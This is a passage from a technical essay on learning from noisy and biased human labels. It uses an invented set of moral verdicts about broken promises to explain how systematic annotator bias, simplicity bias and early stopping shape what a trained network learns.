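Suppose Anna departs from her usual verdict on 1 per cent of clear stories and 40 per cent of close ones. A rule that is wrong about 5 per cent of all stories, all of them close, adds $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ to the disagreement with her labels. A rule that is wrong about 2 per cent, all of them clear, adds $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$. Training would therefore favour the first rule, though it makes more than twice as many mistakes. A fully correct rule would disagree with the labels less than either, because Anna departs from her usual verdict less than half the time on both kinds of story, but a network may not learn it. The labels are only weak evidence about close stories, which, as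 Boerstler and colleagues point out, reveal most about where a person draws the line.

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps correct slips. If Anna slips independently one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine less than once in a thousand. On a close story with a 40 per cent error rate, the majority of three is still wrong 35 per cent of the time. Finding her usual verdict there takes many more answers, but it may also matter less, since she barely prefers one verdict to the other. Repetition can also improve the judgements themselves. *Fallible but improvable (2026)* reports that people become less inconsistent about morally equivalent cases when they judge them again.

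But repeating the same question cannot expose a stable bias. In the invented data set, 5,000 verdicts are lenient only because the promise-breaker tells the story. If Anna has that bias, she will be lenient toward the same narrator every time and score 100 per cent stability. A developer could find the bias by having someone else narrate the same events. If her verdict changed, the developer would know that the narrator affects it, but not which verdict is correct. Assigning narrators at random would also prevent the leniency from being associated with any particular kind of promise, much as shuffling the patients' positions in the kidney studies turned any preference for the left-hand side into ordinary instability. These methods work only for features that the developer thinks to vary. If Anna is harsher on people from a certain town and every version of the story names that town, her verdicts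 will still agree and the developer will not detect the bias.

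## What happens to errors that follow a pattern

If Anna is lenient whenever the promise-breaker tells the story, her mistakes do not cancel out, and a model can learn to predict them. Experiments with random errors cannot show what training does in that case, because random errors are unpredictable as well as wrong. A network that does not learn them might favour correct labels, or it might only favour predictable ones. Experiments need predictable errors to distinguish these two explanations.

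### Correct and false solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solution contained a random mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

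The two solutions to each problem are equally common, so cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each a probability of one half. Researchers usually test for a preference for correct solutions by checking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. A model with no preference can pass this test. If it has learned that half the solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of 12 possible mistakes will appear, it gives 0.5 to the correct solution and about 0.04 to each mistake, so the correct solution has the higher probability in every comparison.

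Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and calculates

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

The table gives the correct solution's share in per cent. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50 per cent, however many mistakes are possible.

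| Parameters | Random mistakes, all possible ones counted | Random mistakes, only the one in the data counted | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

When the mistakes were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability, nine points above an even split. Counting only the mistake in the data would have raised the figure to 77.6 per cent and tripled the apparent preference. Training does little to discourage a nine-point preference, because giving 59 per cent to something that happens half the time raises the loss only from 0.693 to 0.710.

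The smaller models showed no preference on this data set, but their scores are hard to interpret because small models also assign probability to mistakes that never appeared in their training data. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no false solutions, the correct answer's share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters and 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. On a second data set from a different generator, the preference appeared in models with 12 million or more parameters and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million.

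Against a single false rule, no model favoured the correct solution. The shares slightly below 50 per cent reflect the length of the solutions, not a preference for the false rule. The false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the gap almost disappeared. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models ranked the original paragraph above the altered one in slightly under half of the comparisons.

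Random mistakes also do less damage when a model has to write out one answer. The probability of a mistake is then divided among many possible answers, so the correct one can be the most likely even if the model has no bias toward it. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random mistakes, and 35.5 per cent after training with the false rules. This effect is absent when the model has to choose between "wrong" and "acceptable", because the whole probability of a mistake falls on one incorrect answer.

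### When the model can tell which false answer is coming

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict the false answer. These models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and he tested them on problems outside the training data. Each problem had about 17 possible false answers. In one version of the data, he chose among them at random. In another, he took the last digit of a number in the problem, looked it up in a fixed table and added the entry to the correct product. If the table had the entry 4 for the digit 7, the false answer to 27 × 3 would be 85 instead of 81. Half of the answers were still correct, and nothing in a problem revealed whether its answer was one of them.

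| Correct answer's share, per cent | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer chosen at random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| False answer predictable from one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

Tables that depended on the sum of two or three digits were harder to learn, and the share was about 48 to 49 per cent. In another version, the false answer depended on all the numbers in the problem. This rule was just as deterministic, but no model learned it, and the share stayed between 53 and 56 per cent, as it did with random errors. A fixed rule for the errors therefore changed the share only when the model could learn to predict them.

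Despite the low shares, the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the false answer from the table. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer had about 43 per cent of the probability, the table's false answer about 24 per cent, and all other false answers together about 32 per cent. A model that had fully learned the table would have given those other answers no probability. Krestnikov cautions that the share may have fallen because the models were less confident in the correct arithmetic. He cannot rule this out because the random and predictable versions also contained different problems.

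He has withdrawn several claims from the first version of the paper. He had argued that models favour correct answers because a correct system takes less information to store than a jumble of false answers. His main evidence was that models ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in 47 per cent of pairs when the data contained one false rule, and in 79 per cent when it contained two, assigned to problems at random. But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 with two, so the jump arose entirely because the false probability was split between two rules. He then tested false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models discounted false rules for being long, the correct solution's share should have risen with the number of constants, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. He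 also withdrew the claims that consistent errors do better than correct answers and that the preference against random errors appears at every model size.

The rule with one constant is an exception to the main result, even though it is a single consistent error. The correct answer's share was above 50 per cent at every model size and reached 62.6 per cent in the smallest models. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it did worse than the other false rules.

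The proportion of false solutions in the data also matters. The smallest models ranked the false solution first in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed a false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. Random mistakes have less influence, even when there are many of them. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, the correct one made up only 20 per cent of the data, but its share in the 86-million-parameter models was still 36.1 per cent. If most judges share a moral mistake, a model trained on their verdicts will probably repeat it, whereas scattered mistakes would have to be far more common to have the same effect.

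All of this comes from one author's preprint about small models and formal mathematics. Those models were trained from scratch, but a developer training on moral verdicts would normally start with a language model already trained on a lot of text about promises. Such a model might learn some false rules less easily because they conflict with that text. Krestnikov found a hint of this. When he added checks that tied the results of a false rule to other problems, the smallest models ranked the correct solution first in 71 per cent of pairs, up from 47. He did not compute the share for this experiment, so the rise could again be an artefact of comparing pairs.

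### Mistakes that people make

Real annotators' mistakes are partly predictable too, as *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* shows for photographs. The researchers had three online workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and about 18 per cent of the individual labels were wrong. For comparison, they generated artificial labels that mixed up each pair of classes as often as the workers did. If workers labelled a quarter of trucks as automobiles, the researchers gave that same wrong label to a quarter of trucks picked at random.

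A network with standard training scored 4.5 to 6.0 percentage points lower on test images when it learned from a single set of human labels than when it learned from the artificial ones. For a set made from the workers' worst labels, 40 per cent of which were wrong, the difference was 9.0 points. Networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong artificial ones. The human and artificial labels had the same confusion rates, so the extra harm must come from the features of individual images that mislead people. For example, when the researchers sorted the deer photographs into five groups of similar images, the workers' typical mistakes differed from group to group.

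The difference was smaller with 100 classes, at 1.2 points, and it depended on the training method. On the ten-class images, networks trained with Liu and colleagues' penalty, which is meant to hold a network to its early predictions, did slightly better with human labels than with artificial ones.

These mistakes followed a pattern, but workers rarely all made the same one. All three workers chose the correct label for 59.8 per cent of the images and the same label for 60.3 per cent, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5 per cent. A majority vote could therefore halve the error rate to 9 per cent. Moral biases may be harder to correct this way, because if most people are lenient toward whoever tells the story, most judges on a panel will make the same mistake about the same case.

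Whether an error looks patterned also depends on the network. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) placed a pink pixel in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image and made its position the correct label. They then replaced some labels with the class of the object in the photograph. A convolutional network, which is good at recognising objects, can learn these wrong labels as a second rule. A fully connected network recognises objects poorly, so the wrong labels look more like random errors to it.

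With half of the labels replaced, the fully connected network correctly labelled 90.5 per cent of test images and the convolutional network 68.1 per cent. With three quarters replaced, the figures were 60.2 and 27.0 per cent. When Li and colleagues instead flipped half of the labels regardless of the object, the two networks scored almost the same, 75.0 and 74.5 per cent. The fully connected network therefore did better mostly because it could not learn the pattern in the errors.

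Language models can pick up a narrator's tone, dialect and choice of words, so they may be able to learn some biases in human verdicts that a simple classifier could not distinguish from random noise. A more capable model could learn subtler biases, in which case improving the model would make this kind of error worse.

Learning a false pattern can also change a network's internal features. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained three networks on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by connections. The correct label was the largest number stored at any node, and the wrong labels gave the largest number of connections at any node. All three networks made large errors after training with heavy label noise. The researchers then fitted a new output layer to a small set of correct labels and left the rest of each network unchanged. This cut the error about tenfold for the network that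 had no access to the connections and about a thousandfold for the one whose design suited the correct task, but it barely helped the one whose design suited the wrong labels. A developer who hopes to remove a learned bias with a few carefully checked labels might have the same difficulty.

### Simple features that crowd out better ones

Simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a worse rule even when a perfect one is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature. A feature is simple if one piece is enough, with one class on each side. It is complex if the classes alternate along it in, say, seven bands, which takes six pieces.

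In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature predicted the correct class for 95 per cent of examples, while each of many seven-band features predicted it for all of them. Networks trained on this data reached a test accuracy of about 95 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the examples, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, which shows that the networks had ignored the seven-band features. The same networks reached 100 per cent when trained on data without the simple feature, so they were able to learn the seven-band features.

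The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, higher than the simple feature alone could have produced. They had apparently fitted most of the feature's failures one by one instead of learning a rule that covered them. If a crude rule accounts for most of the labels, a model of moral verdicts could fail in the same way, keeping the crude rule and memorizing the exceptions even though a more complicated principle would explain them all.

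Nakkiran and Bansal found that a vote among several networks removes many errors that each network has memorized. Voting does not help when errors follow a pattern, because the networks rely on the same simple feature and so fail on the same cases. Shah and colleagues report that groups of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature.

They built their data sets to make simplicity measurable, and they only conjecture that the results hold more widely. One test used images closer to ordinary ones, each with a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, a zero above every automobile and a one above every truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier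 demonstrations used such partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm just because one group's cases are more complex for the model than another's, even when the data represent all groups equally and contain no obvious shortcut. If some people's promises tend to involve more complicated circumstances, a model might judge those people less accurately even though the labellers treated everyone fairly.

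### The narrator in the promise stories

Assume that, in the invented data set, the promise-breaker narrates the 5,000 stories with lenient verdicts and no others, and leave out the 1,000 promises made under threat. That leaves 84,000 verdicts of "wrong" and 15,000 of "acceptable". On the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation, the net push on the feature that all the stories share, a broken promise, is

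$$84{,}000 \times 0.5 - 15{,}000 \times 0.5 = 34{,}500$$

units toward "wrong". The narrator feature gets $5{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}500$ units toward "acceptable", and the feature peculiar to a single slip gets 0.5. The network therefore learns the common rule first. But it learns the leniency about 5,000 times as fast as any slip, so it will have adopted the bias as a rule long before it has memorized many slips.

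The resulting model answers "wrong" except when the promise-breaker tells the story. It corrects every slip but gives the false verdict on every new story told by a promise-breaker, and more verdicts from the same judges would only strengthen this rule. In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing in a problem indicated whether its solution would be false, so a consistent error that was as common as the correct answer could at most be as likely as the correct answer in the model's output. Here the false verdict appears exactly when the promise-breaker is the narrator, so the model can give it nearly all of the probability in those cases.

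The network learns the bias sooner than the justified exceptions because the bias is more common. If all 1,000 promises made under threat share one recognisable feature, that feature starts with a push of 500 units, a fifth of the push on the narrator feature.

Real biases are rarely this strong. Suppose that hearing the story from the promise-breaker raises the share of "acceptable" verdicts by nine points, about as much as switching between positive and negative wording does when a case divides people evenly. For an ordinary broken promise, the share might rise from 10 to 19 per cent. The model learns the higher figure, but "wrong" is still the more likely verdict, so an application that reports only the more likely verdict gives the correct answer. For a close case, the share might rise from 46 to 55 per cent, which reverses the answer. A mild bias therefore changes the reported answer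 mostly in close cases, where a person's own verdicts are also least stable.

A developer who suspects the bias could rewrite every story in the third person before training. The model would then have no narrator to learn from, just as one of the graph networks had no access to the connections. The lenient verdicts would behave more like random errors, outnumbered 84 to 15. But the rewritten stories may still hint at who the narrator was, since people who tell their own story tend to include details that excuse them.

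### Whether a simpler moral theory is likelier to be true

Someone might reply that the biased model follows a more complicated rule than one that always answers "wrong", and that simpler moral theories are more likely to be true. A network that favours simple rules strongly enough would then not learn the bias. Beckstead's (2013) philosophy dissertation offers a way to assess this reply by comparing moral theorising to fitting a curve through error-prone measurements, where the intuitions are the measurements and the theories are the curves. A complicated enough curve passes through every point but usually predicts new values worse than a simpler curve that misses a few.

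He uses Bayes' rule, which for this purpose can be written as

$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{intuitions}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{intuitions} \mid \text{theory}).$$

The first factor on the right is the prior, the theory's plausibility before one looks at the intuitions. It draws on background knowledge, hunches and general standards, perhaps including simplicity. The second factor depends on both the theory and how one thinks errors arise. Beckstead argues that the more error one expects, the more weight the prior should get, so a few counterexamples should not be enough to reject a theory that fits most intuitions well. People who expect training to remove errors from moral verdicts similarly hope that the network will fit a smooth curve and treat the outlying verdicts as noise.

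The argument does not show that simpler theories are truer. Beckstead says the moral truth may be complex and messy, and he does not try to settle how much weight simplicity should get. Anyone who gives it a lot of weight needs a separate reason to think morality is simple, and philosophers who believe in many irreducible duties would deny that it is.

He also explains why more data may not help. Suppose a compass needle is often off by up to 90 degrees, but equally often in either direction. Anyone who reads it enough times can work out where north is. Now suppose someone reads that compass once and builds a second one that tends to point in the direction of that reading, with some random variation. Averaging many readings of the second compass gives a precise answer that is probably wrong, because they all share the error in that first reading.

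The lenient verdicts are like readings from the second compass. Suppose a person weighing two theories assumes that one verdict in ten is a random slip. Each lenient verdict then has a probability of 0.1 under the theory that every broken promise should be condemned, and 0.9 under the theory that promise-breakers who tell their own story should be excused. Each lenient verdict therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by nine. Even if simplicity made the first theory a billion times likelier at the start, ten lenient verdicts would reverse the odds, and the data set has 5,000. The data easily favour the theory that includes the shared bias because the bias adds only one short clause to the rule.

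This calculation is mistaken because the lenient verdicts are not independent evidence. Beckstead makes the same point against philosophers who multiply variations on a single counterexample. If a bias produced one judgement, it probably produced the judgements about similar cases too, so they add almost no evidence. A careful reasoner would therefore consider another explanation, in which every broken promise is wrong and the judges are biased toward narrators. This predicts the lenient verdicts just as well, so the choice between the two explanations depends on what one knows about judges and on whether it is plausible that the narrator matters morally.

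Ordinary training cannot choose between "the narrator is excused" and "the judges are biased toward the narrator", because the loss measures only how well the network predicts recorded verdicts, and both explanations lead to the same predictions. A stronger preference for simplicity would not help to choose between them. A preference strong enough to remove the 5,000 lenient verdicts would probably also remove the 1,000 justified exceptions, which are fewer and take at least as long to describe.

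What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple for a philosopher. A philosopher might judge simplicity by counting principles, and could state an exception for narrators or for threats in one short clause. For a network, simplicity depends on what its design and earlier training make easy to detect. It can detect a first-person narrator from the word "I", but to recognise a threat it may have to infer what one character could do to another.

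## Whether early stopping can keep the rule and the justified exceptions

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted all its labels. In the invented promise data, a network learns the common rule first, then the biased leniency toward narrators, then the exceptions for promises made under threat, and much later the random slips. A developer who stops before the last stage avoids most of the slips. Finding the right moment is harder without verified verdicts. Keeping the justified exceptions without the bias is harder still, because the network learns the bias first.

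### What the theory guarantees

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that an early-stopped network can correct every wrong label in its training data if the cases fall into tight clusters of roughly equal size, each with a single correct label. Clusters with different labels must lie apart, and the share of wrong labels in each cluster must stay below a limit, which is a quarter when there are two labels. The proof covers networks trained on squared error with one hidden layer that is wide enough for the number of clusters.

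Under these conditions, the network soon gives the correct label to every training case, including the mislabelled ones, and to any new case that lies as close to a cluster's centre as the training cases are. The number of steps needed depends on the clusters, not on the number of examples.

The proof splits the network's error on the recorded labels into two parts. One is the gap between its outputs and the correct labels. Cases in the same cluster share this gap, so changing the weights in a few directions reduces it for all of them at once. The other is the gap between the correct labels and the recorded ones, which differs from one neighbour to the next. To fit this second gap, the network must turn a small difference between two inputs into a large one between their outputs. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak show that the weights must then move a distance that grows as the inputs get closer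 together. A penalty on moving far from the starting weights should therefore have much the same effect as stopping early.

The theorem's implications for the promise stories depend on how the stories cluster. If the promises made under threat form their own cluster, its correct label is "acceptable" and the network learns it. If each justified exception instead lies among ordinary broken promises, its label is wrong by the theorem's definition, and early stopping is guaranteed to remove it.

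The theorem also applies to the stories told by the promise-breaker, even though all 5,000 of their verdicts are wrong, because the mathematics uses nothing about these verdicts except that they agree with each other. If we call "acceptable" the correct label for that cluster, the theorem's conditions hold, and it guarantees that the network learns the bias.

### How many stories an exception needs

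The theorem assumes clusters of similar size, an assumption Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak describe as a convenience. But a group's size still affects how soon a network learns it, and the earlier calculation with equally strong features gives a rough estimate of how much.

Once the network has learned the common rule, it gives "wrong" a probability of about 0.89 on every story. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the two verdicts' probabilities, are then about 2.1. Suppose $m$ stories recorded as "acceptable" share a feature. Each of them pushes the weight on that feature with a strength equal to the probability of "wrong", which is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ when the log-odds are $z$. The model's answer on these stories changes when $z$ reaches zero, after a time of

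$$t = \frac{1}{m}\int_0^{2.1}(1+e^{-z})\,dz \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

In these units, the answer changes at time 0.0006 for the 5,000 narrator stories, 0.003 for the 1,000 threat stories and 3 for a single slip. It also changes at 3 for a justified exception that shares no feature with the others. Stopping at time $t$ therefore keeps every departure from the rule shared by more than $3/t$ stories and drops those shared by fewer, whether or not they are justified.

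The threat exceptions lead the slips by 1,000 to 1 only because each story has a single feature of its own. If each story has 100, a slip changes at 0.03 and the threat stories at about 0.0027, so the lead falls to 11 to 1. Twenty stories about people who broke a promise of secrecy to protect a child would then change at 0.025, only slightly before the slips. Early stopping therefore gives a developer room to keep common exceptions without the slips, but very little room to keep uncommon ones.

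### What held-out verdicts select

Researchers who add label noise on purpose know the correct labels, so they can see when accuracy peaks. On MNIST with artificial noise, it peaked several epochs before memorization set in. A developer with unverified verdicts cannot see this peak. Developers usually hold out some of the training cases instead, measure accuracy on them after every epoch and keep the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that the validation measure then in effect determines which model is kept, and held-out moral verdicts contain the same errors as the rest of the data.

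Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested how much this matters. They trained networks on ten image data sets with artificial label noise, using six different losses, and stopped when accuracy on held-out noisy labels had not improved for ten epochs. In 93 per cent of the 60 settings, this matched or beat stopping on held-out correct labels. For example, with cross-entropy on MNIST, test accuracy was 88.4 per cent when stopping on noisy labels, 88.3 per cent when stopping on correct labels, and 34.2 per cent without early stopping.

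The 93 per cent figure is based on a somewhat loose standard, because Toner and Storkey count a match whenever the ranges from three runs overlap. By that standard, an average of 53.9 with a standard deviation of 27.9 matches one of 75.1. Early stopping also did not always help. On one version of CIFAR-10 in which the errors favoured particular classes, the networks did better without it under all six losses, by about four points on average. Toner and Storkey also warn that when only about 5 per cent of labels are wrong, accuracy can dip and then reach a second, higher peak, which a rule that stops training too soon after the dip would miss.

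They can explain the success for only one kind of noise. If there are $c$ possible labels and every wrong label is equally likely, with a total noise rate of $\eta$, then a model with true error $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

$$R\left(1-\frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right)+\eta.$$

For two labels this is the formula $\eta+(1-2\eta)e$ from earlier, where $e$ is the true error, so the checkpoint that fits the noisy labels best is also the most accurate. Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise gives this guarantee for every possible set of models. When they used noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree, with 42 per cent of labels switched within pairs of classes, the chosen tree was 18 points less accurate than the best one. A neural network on the same data did not have this problem, and they do not know why. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label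 Learning* (2025) offers a proof that scores on noisy and correct labels peak together for satellite images with incomplete labels, but the proof also depends on specific assumptions about the noise.

In all the successful cases, the correct label was still the most likely recorded label for every kind of image. Toner and Storkey raised the noise until this was no longer true, and the two methods immediately diverged. The narrator stories fail this condition at any overall noise rate, because their most likely recorded verdict is wrong.

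The table shows what this would mean for 100,000 held-out promise stories with the same make-up as the training data. Its first four rows follow the order in which the network learns. The fourth assumes that memorized slips recur in new stories as often as they occur in the training data, as they did in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments.

| What the model has learned | Agrees with recorded verdicts | Agrees with correct verdicts |
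|---|---|---|
| Common rule only | 84% | 99% |
| Rule and narrator bias | 89% | 94% |
| Rule, narrator bias and threat exceptions | 90% | 95% |
| All of these, and the slips | 82% | 85% |
| Rule and threat exceptions, without the bias | 85% | 100% |

Agreement with held-out verdicts falls from 90 to 82 per cent once the model has memorized the slips, so a developer can use these verdicts to detect the memorization. But the fully correct model in the last row agrees with only 85 per cent of the recorded verdicts, while the model that has also learned the bias agrees with 90 per cent. A developer who compares the two on unverified verdicts will therefore choose the biased one.

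Checking the model against verified verdicts would not preserve the exceptions in this case. Agreement with the correct verdicts peaks at 99 per cent in the first row, so a developer who selects for overall accuracy would choose the model that condemns everyone who broke a promise made under threat. No stopping time produces the fully correct model, because the network learns the bias before it learns the exceptions.

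A developer can do better by scoring groups of cases separately. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a system that separates real astronomical events from false detections. Some detections labelled false in the training data were real, so the researchers chose the checkpoint by how rarely it rejected detections they had injected themselves, whose labels they trusted most. For promises, the developer could similarly use a few hundred verified stories about threats. But a checkpoint that gets these right would also have the narrator bias, so the developer would have to deal with the bias first, for example by rewriting the stories in the third person. If that hides the narrator completely, agreement with the recorded verdicts rises from 84 to 85 per cent as the network learns the exceptions, then falls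 as it memorizes slips, so the developer can select the right model using held-out verdicts. The held-out set must be large to show this, because a sample of 1,000 stories contains only about ten threats.

### Stopping rules that need no held-out labels

Holding out verdicts also leaves fewer for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a rule, Label Wave, that avoids this. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted label has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns common patterns, then rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because this also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled examples. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs and stops training at the average's first low point.

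On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of labels wrong, the network selected by the rule had a test accuracy of 81.6 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent at the best epoch. Holding out 5 to 30 per cent of the noisy training data for validation gave 80.3 to 77.4 per cent. Much of the rule's advantage over this method probably comes from having more training data. Yuan and colleagues say the rule does not apply when there is very little noise, because the unstable period may never come. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, however, its accuracy was still within about half a point of the best epoch's.

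The count of changed answers also rises when a network learns an exception. In the promise data, the model changes its answer on 5,000 training stories when it learns the narrator bias and on 1,000 when it learns the threat exceptions. A low point in the count could come before either change, or the averaging could hide both. Where Label Wave stops would then depend on how many epochs it averages, and the count would not show what the model had learned by then.

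Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran measure memorization more directly in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022). They give random labels to a small batch of images, take one training step on it, and record how much the loss on that batch falls. This step does not affect the real training. They define the model's susceptibility as the average fall over the course of training. In one example, a network trained on correct labels needed 99 steps on a photograph of a deer labelled "cat" before it predicted "cat", while a network trained on data with 50 per cent label noise needed two.

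Susceptibility correlated strongly (0.88) with the share of wrong training labels that networks had fitted. From many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent noise, Forouzesh and colleagues chose those with low susceptibility and high accuracy on the recorded labels. The chosen networks had an average test accuracy of 76.2 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for networks chosen with knowledge of the correct labels. This is a good result for a method that needs no correct labels, but it would not help with the narrator bias. A biased model fits the recorded verdicts better, and can do so without becoming more susceptible to random labels. Choosing by these two measures would therefore favour the biased model, as choosing by held-out verdicts does.

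In the most recent comparison of stopping rules, Baygorrea and Gomes tested a new rule based on a quantity that is zero when a prediction is completely undecided or certain, and higher in between. The rule stops training when the average of this quantity over the training set peaks. On MNIST, it did about as well as established rules when up to 40 per cent of labels were wrong, but much worse at 60 per cent or more, where the peak came after memorization had begun. Established rules also beat it under pair-flip noise, where the peak came within the first two epochs. A signal that works when errors are spread evenly may fail when they consistently favour particular wrong answers, as moral biases do.

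### Stopping the layers at different times

All of these rules stop training every layer at the same time. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that noisy labels harm some layers more than others. They trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different lengths of time, froze its early layers and retrained the rest on correct labels. The last layers peaked sooner than the early layers and deteriorated more afterwards.

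They therefore trained the whole network for 25 epochs, then reinitialised the later layers and trained them for 7 epochs with the earlier layers frozen. They then did the same with the final layer for 5 epochs. With half of the labels wrong and the errors evenly spread, this raised test accuracy from 70.8 to 75.9 per cent. With 45 per cent pair-flip noise, accuracy rose only from 60.6 to 62.4 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Toner and Storkey object that the method fixes the number of epochs in advance, and that it is unclear how to choose that number without correct labels.

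Bai and colleagues also report how many correct labels an early-stopped network fails to predict, which matters more for justified exceptions. With ordinary early stopping and 20 per cent of labels wrong, the network's predictions matched 88.5 per cent of the correct labels, and 98.8 per cent of the labels they matched were correct. The predictions therefore differed from about 14,200 of the 50,000 labels, and roughly 4,600 of those, nearly a third, were correct. The predictions matched more of the correct labels, 92.7 per cent, when the layers were stopped separately.

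These figures do not show whether the rejected images were rare kinds or just difficult ones. Yuan and colleagues tested Label Wave on data in which some classes had far fewer images than others. Its accuracy came within a point of the best epoch's, but they report only overall accuracy, which could hide heavy losses in the small classes. Feldman's long-tail argument gives a reason to expect such losses, since a network that has not yet stored individual examples cannot use them to classify similar cases.

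One response is to sort the training examples by how the network learned them. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a label as probably correct if the loss on it falls steadily throughout training. If the loss falls but two networks do not consistently agree on the example, the method treats it as a boundary case and trains on its label more cautiously. It ignores labels whose loss does not fall steadily. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noise, including the boundary cases raised accuracy from 94.7 to 96.8 per cent, so labels that would be discarded by simply dividing them into clean and noisy can be worth keeping. Close moral cases might benefit in the same way. A lone justified exception probably would not, because the loss on it rises while the network learns the common rule, as it does for a mistaken label, so the method would ignore it.

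### Language models and few passes

Nearly all of these experiments used images. Yuan and colleagues also tried Label Wave on news articles, where it came within about half a point of the best epoch, but they used a small three-layer network rather than a language model.

A language model sees most of its pretraining text about once, which has much the same effect as early stopping. Suppose that, in the promise calculation, the training steps are just large enough for the model to learn the threat exceptions in one pass. It then learns the narrator bias in a fifth of a pass. Learning a slip takes about 1,000 passes if each story has one unique feature, and about ten if each has 100. In a single pass, the model therefore learns any bias that many texts share, but not slips or lone exceptions. But if a false verdict appears on 1,000 web pages, the model trains on it 1,000 times in one pass,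 as often as on all the threat exceptions together.

During a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on each batch before the model trains on it measures how well the model predicts unseen verdicts, without a separate held-out set. This loss has the same weakness as the loss on held-out verdicts, though, because it also falls when the model learns the narrator bias.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further for a particular task, usually repeats its data only a few times. The 2025 experiments by Morris and colleagues and by Du and colleagues suggest that this leaves many slips unlearned, but both groups trained small models from scratch. A large pretrained model can recognize an individual story by many more features, so it may memorize a slip in fewer passes. It also represents threats before fine-tuning starts, so it may need fewer examples to learn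 that a threat excuses a broken promise.

A developer can measure whether the model learns the exception before it starts memorizing wrong verdicts. One way to track memorization is to deliberately reverse the verdicts on a few hundred training stories and count, after each pass, how many of the reversed verdicts the model repeats. Accuracy on verified threat stories, measured at the same points, shows whether the model has learned the exception.

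The effect of early stopping also depends on the initial weights. In the theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, an early-stopped network stays close to its initial weights, which are random and contain no moral views. A pretrained model's weights reflect the judgements in its training text. If the model already excuses breaking a promise made under threat, a short fine-tuning run will probably preserve that exception, whereas a long run in which nearly every verdict is "wrong" might override it. But stopping early will also tend to preserve an existing bias, such as excusing promise-breakers who tell their own story, even if the developer has removed every trace of that bias from the new verdicts.

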